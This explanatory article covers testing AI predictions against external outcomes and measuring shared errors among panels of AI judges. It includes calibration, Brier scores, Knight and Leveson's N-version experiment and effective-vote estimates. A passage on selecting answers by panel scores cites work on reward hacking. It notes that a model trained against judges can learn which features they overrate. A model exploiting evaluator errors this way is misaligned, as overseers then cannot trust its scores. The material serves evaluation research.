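# Validating AI predictions against outcomes external to the system's own training

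## What an external outcome is and why it is used as a test

An external outcome is an event or measurement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system did not train on, could not see when it made its prediction, and did not help to produce or record. Evaluators test the system by comparing its predictions with such outcomes. For example, next week's rainfall is an external outcome for a weather model, and a laboratory's first measurement of a new compound is one for a model of drug binding.

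Developers more often use easier tests. They score the system on stored examples, or they check that it agrees with another system. Both tests are informative, but a wrong prediction can pass either one if the stored examples or the other system contains the same mistake.

### Training data and held-out test sets

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. During training, an algorithm sets the parameters by running the model on examples with recorded answers, measuring the gap between prediction and answer, and changing the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this many times. For a model that predicts drug binding, an example might consist of a protein, a small molecule and a recorded strength of binding.

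A good score on the training examples proves little. The course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* give a simple case: on its own training data, a fitted straight line can never do worse than a constant guess, even if the data are random noise, because a flat line is one of the lines available. Developers therefore keep back part of the data as a held-out test set and use it only to score the finished model. For n test items with inputs xᵢ and recorded answers yᵢ, the test error of a model f is the average

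(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded answer.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify using this average to estimate the model's error on new items. The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Developers can break the first condition without training on the test set, by trying many models and keeping the one with the lowest test error. That model's test error will understate its true error, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. The course notes mention a competitor on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, who reached second place on the public leaderboard by this kind of selection and then fell below one of the supplied baselines when the organisers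 scored the entries on fresh data.

None of the three conditions concerns whether the recorded answers are true. Suppose a database wrongly records 10% of its molecules as active, and these molecules share a recognisable chemical feature. If a developer draws both the training set and the test set from that database, both will contain the error. A model that reproduces the database perfectly then scores 100%, while a model that gives the true answer for every molecule scores 90%. A larger test set would only measure this gap more precisely.

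Real databases contain errors of this kind. Some small molecules clump together in solution and interfere with proteins indiscriminately, so screening tests register activity where there is no specific binding. In *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI*, Sturm, Teufel and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that 15–20% of small molecules in public databases clump under standard screening conditions, and they warn that models trained on many false hits tend to propose unusable compounds. Quercetin, a plant compound, is known to clump. *Cheminformatics in Natural Product-based Drug Discovery* reports that in July 2020 the public PubChem database listed it as active in more than 800 assays (laboratory tests), over half of those with a conclusive result.

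Random scatter in the records limits how well any model can score, but it does not favour a model that is wrong in one particular direction. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, Landrum and Riniker (2024) compared repeated IC50 measurements in ChEMBL, a database of published activity measurements. The IC50 is the concentration of a compound that halves a protein's activity. For the same compound and target protein, 27% of the pairs of values differed by more than a factor of ten. Strict matching of the assay conditions cut this to 13% but discarded almost 99% of the data.

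A model can also benefit from regularities in a source that are not errors. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) trained a classifier to guess from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 authors had published it. They then used a second model to predict activity from only those guesses and the identity of the target protein. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A comparable model that received the molecular structure scored 0.656. The author guesses carried a good deal of structural information, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of authorship from that of structure. Still, a model could get a respectable score on this kind of test set by mostly learning which laboratories work on which proteins.

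### Three checks on a model of drug binding

A drug candidate usually has to bind to a particular protein, its target. The AI model Boltz-2 predicts the shape the protein and molecule form together and how strongly they bind. A company deciding whether to rely on such a model could look at its score on held-out database entries, its agreement with a second model, or how well its predictions match new laboratory measurements.

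The held-out score is the easiest to get, because the answers already exist. Its weakness is that the test entries may closely resemble the training entries. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, examined PDBbind, the main public training collection, and the benchmark developers normally use to test models trained on it. They found that 49% of the test complexes had a near match in the training data. They then wrote a program that does no learning and simply averages the recorded values of the five most similar training entries. Its predictions correlated with the test answers at 0.716 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none), which was competitive with some published neural networks.

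Graber and colleagues also removed the near matches, along with some duplication inside the training data, and retrained two leading models. Pafnucy's typical error rose from 1.05 to 1.48 on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten, while the other model's performance fell much less. They then deleted the protein from the input of their own model. When trained on the unfiltered collection, this version still beat several published methods, although no model can work out how two molecules fit together from a description of only one. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites drops in correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 for several other published models on a stricter split of the same collection. A held-out score can therefore fail to reveal memorisation as well as errors in the source.

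Checking a model's predictions against a second model's requires no measured answers, which makes it attractive for new compounds. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that uses only the small molecule as input, on four target proteins. The two models agreed for only one protein, whose compounds have close relatives in the public database of protein structures. Their agreement may well have reflected familiar chemistry, and it would have been a poor guide to how accurate the models are on unfamiliar compounds.

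Agreement between systems can miss a shared error, a mistake that several systems make in the same direction on the same item. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) could look for such errors because it had crystal structures showing where each molecule actually sits. The study tested Boltz-2 and two similar models, AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, on a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3's placement errors correlated at 0.72 with those of Chai-1 and at 0.45 with those of a docking program, which scores a molecule's fit using simplified physics. All the methods misplaced one flexible compound, yet AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 gave it high confidence values (86 out of 100 and 0.91 out of 1).

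The same study compared predictions with potency measurements that Kim and colleagues had made on 202 of their compounds and had not disclosed, so the models could hardly have trained on them. Boltz-2's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.6, the best result of any method in the comparison. But its predictions of absolute potency were poor. The average error was 1.6 kcal/mol, equivalent to a factor of about 15 in concentration, and most predictions overestimated potency. Predicting the average potency for every compound would have given an error of 0.93 kcal/mol. A straight-line correction reduced Boltz-2's error to 0.7 kcal/mol, but fitting that correction requires some measured potencies. Without it, a company could use the model to choose which compound to make next, but not to determine a compound's actual potency.

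New measurements have limits too. The compounds in this set belong mostly to four chemical families and all bind to one protein. On three other proteins, where the task was to separate binders from non-binders, Boltz-2 did somewhat better than docking on one, clearly worse on another and about equally well on the third. Docking had selected those candidates, which biased the comparison in its favour. An assay can also be wrong, and repeating a screening test that gives false results when molecules clump will repeat the error. Clumping is unlikely to explain the results here, because crystal structures show the molecules in the protein's active site.

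### Outcomes and labels

An outcome is what happened, whereas a label is what someone judged to be true. Evaluators can use either as an anchor, the reference value against which they measure a system's errors, but it is often unclear which one a published accuracy figure is based on.

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes a case from an 11-month study of a health care organisation. Its managers were considering an AI tool that sorts mammograms into likely cancer and likely benign. The tool had made headlines by outperforming every human expert in a test. When the managers asked where the test's correct answers came from, they learned that a panel of radiologists had supplied them, each judging from a single mammogram. The accepted standard for this diagnosis is the biopsy result together with the patient's later health.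 The result therefore showed that the tool matched the panel's opinion better than individual radiologists did. If a tumour had been invisible on that one image, the panel would have labelled the case benign, and the test would have counted the tool as correct for missing it.

Developers use labels partly because most patients never have a biopsy, and because experts have no agreed way to settle some questions, such as exactly where a brain tumour ends. In hiring, Lebovitz and colleagues contrast passing all the interviews, which is commonly used as the correct answer for AI tools, with performing well in the job for years afterwards. The difference between labels and external outcomes is partly one of degree, because outcomes can also involve judgement. A pathologist has to interpret a biopsy, and a database entry that calls a molecule "active" combines a measurement with someone's choice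 of threshold.

### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, so evaluators look at many forecasts together. A system is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

A useful model must distinguish between cases as well as be calibrated. Suppose 40 of 100 compounds bind. A model that gives every compound a 40% chance of binding is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing between them. A model that gives 70% to 50 of the compounds, of which 35 bind, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 bind, is equally well calibrated and far more useful. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible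 while remaining calibrated.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Here are three forecasts that a compound will bind:

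| Compound | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | bound (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 0.6 | did not bind (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | did not bind (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The sum is 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. If the forecast for compound B had been 0.95, the score would have been about 0.318, worse than the 0.25, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

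Forecasters also cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when q equals p. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The two calibrated models above score 0.24 and 0.15. These scores depend on how predictable the events are, so evaluators usually convert them into skill scores, which measure improvement over a simple baseline forecast.

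### Backtests and live tests

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. The date is useful but not guaranteed to be accurate. It is September 2021 for AlphaFold 3 and June 2023 for Boltz-2.

A backtest uses events that have already happened and restricts the system to information from before them. The potency test by Kim and colleagues was a backtest, despite the word "prospective" in the paper's title, because the laboratory already had the measurements and relied on never having disclosed them to keep them from the system. In *STORM* (2026), Boltz-2's correlation with measured binding was about 0.30 on a test set split by date, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 on three other benchmarks, though these sets differ in more than their dates.

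In a live test, evaluators record the predictions before the outcome exists or anyone knows it. *CACHE Challenge #3* did this for the same viral protein. Up to 25 teams each had three months to pick 100 purchasable compounds, which the organisers then bought and tested.

### The steps of a validation

1. Establish how independent the existing checks are. Find out what each system trained on and how closely the test items resemble it. A lookup program like the one Graber and colleagues wrote is a quick way to see how much of a score mere similarity can explain.
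2. Choose the outcome. Decide what will count as the prediction coming true, who will measure it and by what method, and do this before any results arrive. If only a label is available, record who made the judgement and what they had in front of them.
3. Hide the outcome from the system. A live test does this most securely. A backtest calls for a search for leakage, meaning any route by which information about the outcome reaches the system before it predicts.
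4. Choose the domain. Cases unlike the training data give memory the least to work with, and they are often the cases for which people want predictions.
5. Score the predictions with a measure fixed in advance, next to a baseline such as the average value.
6. Decide how far the result carries. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit. For Boltz-2, the measurements by Kim and colleagues support using it to rank related compounds on one viral protein. They do not support taking its uncorrected potency values at face value, there or on other proteins.

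## Why AI systems can agree with each other and all be wrong

People often ask several AI systems the same question and trust the answer that most of them give. This is sound if the systems make their mistakes independently, but systems that tend to make the same mistakes can agree often and still be wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority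 is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p = 0.8, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three independent voters, 94.2% with five, and 98.0% with nine. The theorem follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to p, which is more than half.

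Voters can violate the independence assumption without communicating. Jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to make the same mistake, even if each votes in secret. The encyclopedia entry lists other common causes, such as shared language, concepts and methods.

Suppose nine judges are each right on 80% of questions overall. On 90% of the questions the evidence is ordinary, and each judge is right 85% of the time. On the other 10% the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right 35% of the time. Within each group, the judges err independently. The majority is then right about 91% of the time, compared with 98% under Condorcet's assumptions. Enlarging the panel eventually lowers the figure towards 90%, because a very large panel is almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

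Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar limit for a smoother model. Each judge votes according to an underlying score, part of which is common to all judges. If ρ is the correlation between the judges' scores, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.58, close to the average that Li and Hai estimated between language models from different families, the limit is about 13.5%. A single judge errs 20% of the time. (ρ describes the underlying scores, so it is not the same number as the correlation between the mistakes themselves.)

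Even a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it seems if its judges tend to make the same mistakes. If 14 independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all of them will be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In the simulations in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), this happens on about one question in 2,000 when the judges' underlying scores correlate at 0.2, and one in 66 when they correlate at 0.5.

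In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

For two judges that accept or reject claims, the effect of correlation has an exact formula. Let p₁ be the probability that the first judge accepts a false claim, and p₂ the same for the second. Code each mistake as 1 and each correct rejection as 0. The product of the two codes is 1 only when both judges are wrong, so the covariance of the codes is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation:

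r = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases where AI systems agree and are all wrong. The rate of false agreement is the rate for independent judges plus the increase due to correlation between them.

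Suppose two judges evaluate 1,000 claims, half of them false. Each judge accepts 20% of the false claims and rejects 20% of the true ones, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.4 for both kinds of claim. The probability that both accept a false claim is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104. They both accept a true claim when neither is wrong about it, which has probability 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.104 = 0.704.

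| | One judge | Two judges, r = 0 | Two judges, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted (of 500) | 100 | 20 | 52 |
| True claims accepted (of 500) | 400 | 320 | 352 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 20% | 5.9% | 12.9% |

An independent second judge therefore removes most of the risk in the accepted claims, while a correlated one removes about a third. But the correlated judges agree more often, on 80.8% of all claims versus 68% for the independent pair. Choosing judges by their agreement rate would therefore favor the pair whose agreement is weaker evidence.

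Judges need to be accurate as well as independent. A judge that decides by tossing a coin is independent of every other judge, but if it replaced the second judge here, 20% of the jointly accepted claims would be false, the same as with one judge alone. Improving accuracy can also help more than modestly increasing diversity. Lowering r from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the share of false claims that both judges accept from 10.4% to 8.8%, whereas halving one judge's error rate and keeping r at 0.4 reduces it to 6.8%.

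If r is unknown, the error rates alone allow a wide range of false agreement rates. False agreement cannot exceed the error rate of the better judge, since that judge has to be wrong too. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%. The judges' false agreement rate is 0.5% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 5% if they are not.

### Shared and private error

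Many judges give scores instead of verdicts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse panels of this kind. Leaving aside constant differences in how generous the judges are, the score that judge j gives to an answer is

scoreⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error common to all the judges, and uⱼ is judge j's private error. For example, suppose an answer deserves a 5, and all the judges overrate it by 2 because it sounds confident. With private errors of +0.3, −0.4 and +0.1, three judges give it 7.3, 6.6 and 7.1. The average is 7.0. The private errors have cancelled and the shared error is still there in full.

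The private errors will not usually cancel exactly, but they shrink as the panel grows. If the shared and private parts are independent and the private errors all have the same variance, the average of J judges has error variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.4 and a private variance of 0.6, a single judge has an error variance of 1. Averaging three judges lowers it to 0.6, and averaging nine lowers it to 0.47, which is about as good as averaging two independent judges. Adding more judges cannot lower it below 0.4.

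Disagreement has the opposite limitation. Subtract the panel's average from one judge's score, and both q and c drop out, because they are the same for everyone. What remains is the difference between that judge's private error and the average private error. The expected squared disagreement is therefore

((J − 1)/J) Var(u),

which does not contain the shared error at all.

Judges can disagree little and still have a large error if most of their error is shared. For example, if nine judges each have an error variance of 1, of which 0.9 is shared and 0.1 is private, their disagreement is only 0.09, but the error variance of their average is 0.91. If instead 0.1 is shared and 0.9 is private, they disagree nine times as much (0.8), but the error variance of their average is only 0.2.

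### Why the scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate shared error from quality.

1. Write every score as true quality plus the judge's error.
2. Choose any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. For instance, h could be +1 for confident-sounding answers and −1 for hesitant ones, if there are equally many of each.
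3. Imagine a second world in which the quality of each answer is q + h and every judge's error is smaller by h.
4. Add the two parts together. Since (q + h) + (error − h) = q + error, every judge gives every answer the same score as before.
5. Any calculation on the scores must therefore give the same result in both worlds. This includes averages, correlations and disagreement. But the shared error differs between them by h.

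In the first world, the judges might be overrating confident answers, and in the second, those answers might really be better. Adding judges would not help, since the same h can move between quality and error for all of them. A reference value from outside the panel can help, as long as its errors are unrelated to those of the judges. The proof also allows extra assumptions about how errors arise, but these have to come from somewhere other than the scores.

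Gorbett and colleagues reach a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts, using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. Suppose two judges both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and both reject "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Both are wrong, but someone who cannot check the arithmetic could not distinguish their verdicts from those of two judges who are right. If both judges accept both statements, however, they must share a mistake, and anyone can see this without knowing which statement is true. Such contradictions give only a minimum for the amount of shared error, because they do not reveal shared mistakes that are consistent.

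Some statistical methods estimate the right answers from votes alone by assuming that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, but that assumption is in doubt for AI systems. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan) gives examples in which such methods return the opposite of the best-supported verdict. It also proves that, when judges share hidden influences, the resulting loss does not shrink to zero as judges are added.

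### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control wing flaps on the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals. The argument for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Some engineers also proposed to save on testing by counting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have detected errors the versions shared.

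In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

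Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The programs' individual failure rates and the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common mistakes were mostly subtle. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. A shared curriculum probably doesn't explain the common mistakes, because in the preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs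 from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of them.

Knight and Leveson hypothesize that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also hypothesize that compilers and testing tend to catch individuals' unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, screening could make programs more reliable and their remaining errors more alike. They caution that they studied one small problem, and that their result shows only that N-version programming is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

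In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case screen. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

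Voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues formed every possible panel of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for panels. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst panel 419 times. Voting eliminated most of the failures that occurred in only one program, but a panel in which two members made the circle mistake would still make it.

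### Where shared error comes from

Most large language models learn from large parts of the public internet, so their training texts overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) offers this overlap as one of three possible reasons that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar forecasting errors. The other two are similar training on human feedback and similar network architecture. Spiro does not try to separate their effects.

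Comparisons across many models give some support to these explanations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. The comparison doesn't isolate a cause, because two models from one company may share data, staff, methods and test sets. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, possibly because they get the easy questions right and fail mainly on questions that mislead everyone.

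Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence, but few exist. Afrin and Shihab describe work by Eisenstein and colleagues on panels of reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score answers. Panels whose members already differed before that training were more useful than panels whose members differed only in that training. A common starting point therefore produces shared error. But all members still shared some failures, and the result does not isolate the effect of the training texts.

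Gorbett and colleagues ran a narrower test with probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. They first trained the two probes in each pair on the same labelled examples, then retrained them on separate halves. The error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and barely changed for the other. False agreement stayed the same. Sharing labelled examples therefore explained little of the overlap in errors. The test did not change the underlying language models, so it cannot show how much their shared training text contributes.

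Human misconceptions in those texts are a plausible source of error, but the evidence is indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on ten features of 300 writing systems. On 172 of the 3,000 items, all four gave the same wrong answer. If the models had equal error rates and erred independently, each would have to be wrong almost half the time to share that many wrong answers. The shared errors are consistent with a written record that covers some scripts much better than others, but the count alone cannot establish the cause. In the Colombian law test, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An attractive wrong option can produce this result whether the models learned the misconception from people or made a similar inference themselves.

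Spiro compares the models with people more directly, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas correlated at 0.87 with those of the language models, as one would expect if the models had inherited the errors. But with only five data points, the correlation could easily be a coincidence.

Models can also inherit errors from each other, because developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one generated. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) explains that the older model's imperfections make such text differ systematically from real data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the new model can exaggerate the older one's social biases. If two companies use the same older model, their products could share its mistakes.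 Developers may well also push their models towards the same errors if they use similar human raters, and so reward the same style of answer, or if they keep the models that do best on the same benchmarks. It is clear enough how each of these practices could lead to shared errors, but it is still conjecture how much of the similarity between today's models they explain.

Some of the overlap is an artefact of testing. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied why certain questions tend to be right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letter rather than the content, and it depended mainly on one small model. Wrong answer keys also create overlap, because two accurate models will both be marked wrong on a mislabelled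 question.

### Selecting the answer that the judges like best

Developers also use panels of judges to choose between answers. A model generates several candidates, a panel scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. This selects for quality, but also for scoring errors in the answer's favour. Even if the panel's errors average zero over all the candidates, the error in the winner's score will usually be positive.

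Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the panel is so large that the judges' individual errors average out, leaving only a shared error with a variance of 0.4. Suppose also that quality and the shared error are independent and normally distributed. The panel overrates a randomly chosen answer by 0 on average, but it overrates the highest-scoring of 4 answers by 0.35, of 32 by 0.70 and of 1,000 by 1.10. In this model, the selected answers get better as the number of candidates grows, but by less than their scores rise. The judges disagree about the winner no more than about any other answer, so their disagreement can't be used to detect the overrating.

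Under somewhat more general assumptions, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement due to selection is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. Adding judges can't reduce v below a floor set by the error they share, but K can keep growing. Training a model against the panel's scores is a stronger form of selection, because the model can learn which features the panel overrates and produce more of them.

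Afrin and Shihab also tried selection on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. The candidates came from a small model that solves only about 3% of such problems. Given 32 candidates per problem, a panel of five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems and passed over a correct candidate for another 27%. Averaging the scores of five judges worked somewhat better than using a single judge and overstated the winner's quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

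*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models can select answers better than a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution. According to its analysis, the deciding condition is low correlation between the models' errors.

The same problem arises when a developer uses a language model as a judge to choose between other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues had language models grade other models on multiple-choice questions, using the judge's own answers as the key. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions the judges had got wrong.

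## Measuring how much AI systems share their errors

An evaluator cannot detect the errors the judges share from their answers alone, but can measure them by comparing those answers with trusted answers to a sample of questions. The evaluator can then estimate how far to trust the same panel on similar questions that have no answers yet.

### The procedure

1. Collect questions with trusted answers, of the same kind as the ones the systems will face in use. A few hundred may be enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that the estimates settled after about 200 to 300 items.
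2. Run every system on every question. Code each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. For each pair of systems, compute the correlation between their two columns of 1s and 0s. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 180. Independent systems would both be wrong on about 90, so the error correlation is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43.
4. Find out how much correlation the difficulty of the questions would produce by itself. Sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty, shuffle each system's column separately within each band, and compute the correlations again. Repeat this many times. Shuffling preserves the number of errors each system makes in each band but breaks any closer link between the systems.
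5. Average the unshuffled correlations over all pairs to get r, and convert r into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the k judges on the panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli takes this formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The formula follows from the earlier one for the error variance of a panel's average. If each judge's error has variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r, the shared part of the variance is rv and the private part is (1 − r)v, so the average of k judges has variance rv + (1 − r)v/k. The average of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

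For nine judges with an average correlation of r = 0.391, the effective number of votes is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

### Kohli's nine judges

The figure of 0.391 comes from Kohli's test of nine language models that seven developers released in 2024 or 2025. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The main test set had 1,000 items. A hundred people had answered each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

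All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set. On 29 of the 51, the models chose the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

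The formula assumes that every pair of models has the same correlation, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second method without this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16 effective votes. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and adding some randomness to the answers also made little difference. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more alike and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

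Kohli also estimated that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this test set and two similar ones, roughly twice as many as the models. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 that people had given to each item. The comparison also favours people because their most common answer counts as correct, so no wrong answer can be more popular with them than the right one, while the models can all prefer a wrong answer.

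### Correlation from difficulty alone

The judges' errors would correlate somewhat even if the judges shared only the questions. Suppose every judge is wrong on 10% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, with half the questions in each group, and the judges err independently within each group. Across all the questions, their errors then correlate at 0.12, because a mistake by one judge suggests that the question was hard. By the formula, nine such judges are worth 4.6 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most about 8.

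Yet a large enough panel of these judges would be right on nearly every question, because most of them are right even on the hard ones. The effective number of votes describes how much the share of mistaken judges varies from question to question. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, and it can underrate a panel whose errors overlap only because some questions are harder than others. The shuffled comparison helps identify such cases.

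Kohli sorted items into three bands of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item. The shuffled data had an average correlation of 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to 0.391. Kohli also simulated judges who had the same error patterns as the real models within each band but voted independently. The simulated panel was right on 94% of the items, compared with 72% for the real panel. With ten bands instead of three, difficulty accounted for 13.5% of this gap, and for up to about a third on other test sets.

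These bands may not capture everything that makes an item hard for a model. An item that is clear to people but confuses language models sits in an easy band and adds to the unexplained correlation. It arguably belongs there, because evaluators want to find questions that mislead every model.

### Surveys of many models

Kim, Garg and colleagues covered far more models and used a different measure, which was how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would probably also agree more often than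 it predicts.

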